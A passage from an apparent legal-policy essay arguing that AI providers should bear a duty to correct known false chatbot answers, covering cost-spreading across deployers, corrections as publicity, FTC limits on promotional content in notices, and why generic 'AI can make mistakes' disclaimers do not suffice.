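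The argument is strongest if a court compares the cost of warning everyone with the single injury in the case before it. But a large manufacturer's warning also protects more people, so the court should compare the total cost with the total danger. For AI firms, the cost per person may even fall with size, because searching for an error is expensive while sending one more email costs almost nothing. It therefore makes sense for the provider to do the search once for all its deployers. A dentist whose booking chatbot gave patients bad advice would then mainly have to forward the provider's message.

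Firms could also use corrections as publicity, though corrections are rarely good advertising. Workado's email to customers about its false accuracy claim ended by encouraging them to keep using its tool, and people in one experiment trusted a chatbot more when it corrected itself. But in Johar's experiments, people who had liked an advertiser thought less of it after a correction. In Ablon's survey, which used a nationally representative panel according to the FTC's *Putting Disclosures to the Test Workshop Transcript Segment 3*, 77% of people were satisfied with how the company had responded to a data breach, but 11% stopped doing business with it, 23% did less, and only 1% did more. The breach itself may have driven away more customers than the notice did.

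The simplest safeguard is to ban promotional content from the message, as the FTC did with the email to buyers of fake prison-calling plans. If a firm still gains some goodwill by promptly admitting a mistake, that is mostly a benefit because it gives other firms a reason to do the same.

Finally, firms may argue that they already warn users that AI can make mistakes. The Chinese court gave some weight to such a warning when it rejected a user's claim over false university information. But it was deciding whether the provider was at fault for the original error, whereas a duty to correct concerns what a firm does once it knows that a particular answer is false. New York's bill would also limit this defense, since a business could not escape liability merely by telling users that they were talking to a chatbot.

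A general warning also doesn't identify which answer is wrong. Textron's golf car had a warning about riding on the back, but it was on the dashboard and so would not warn a passenger in that position. Similarly, a voter who has read repeatedly that the chatbot can make mistakes still has no reason to think it was wrong about her registration deadline.
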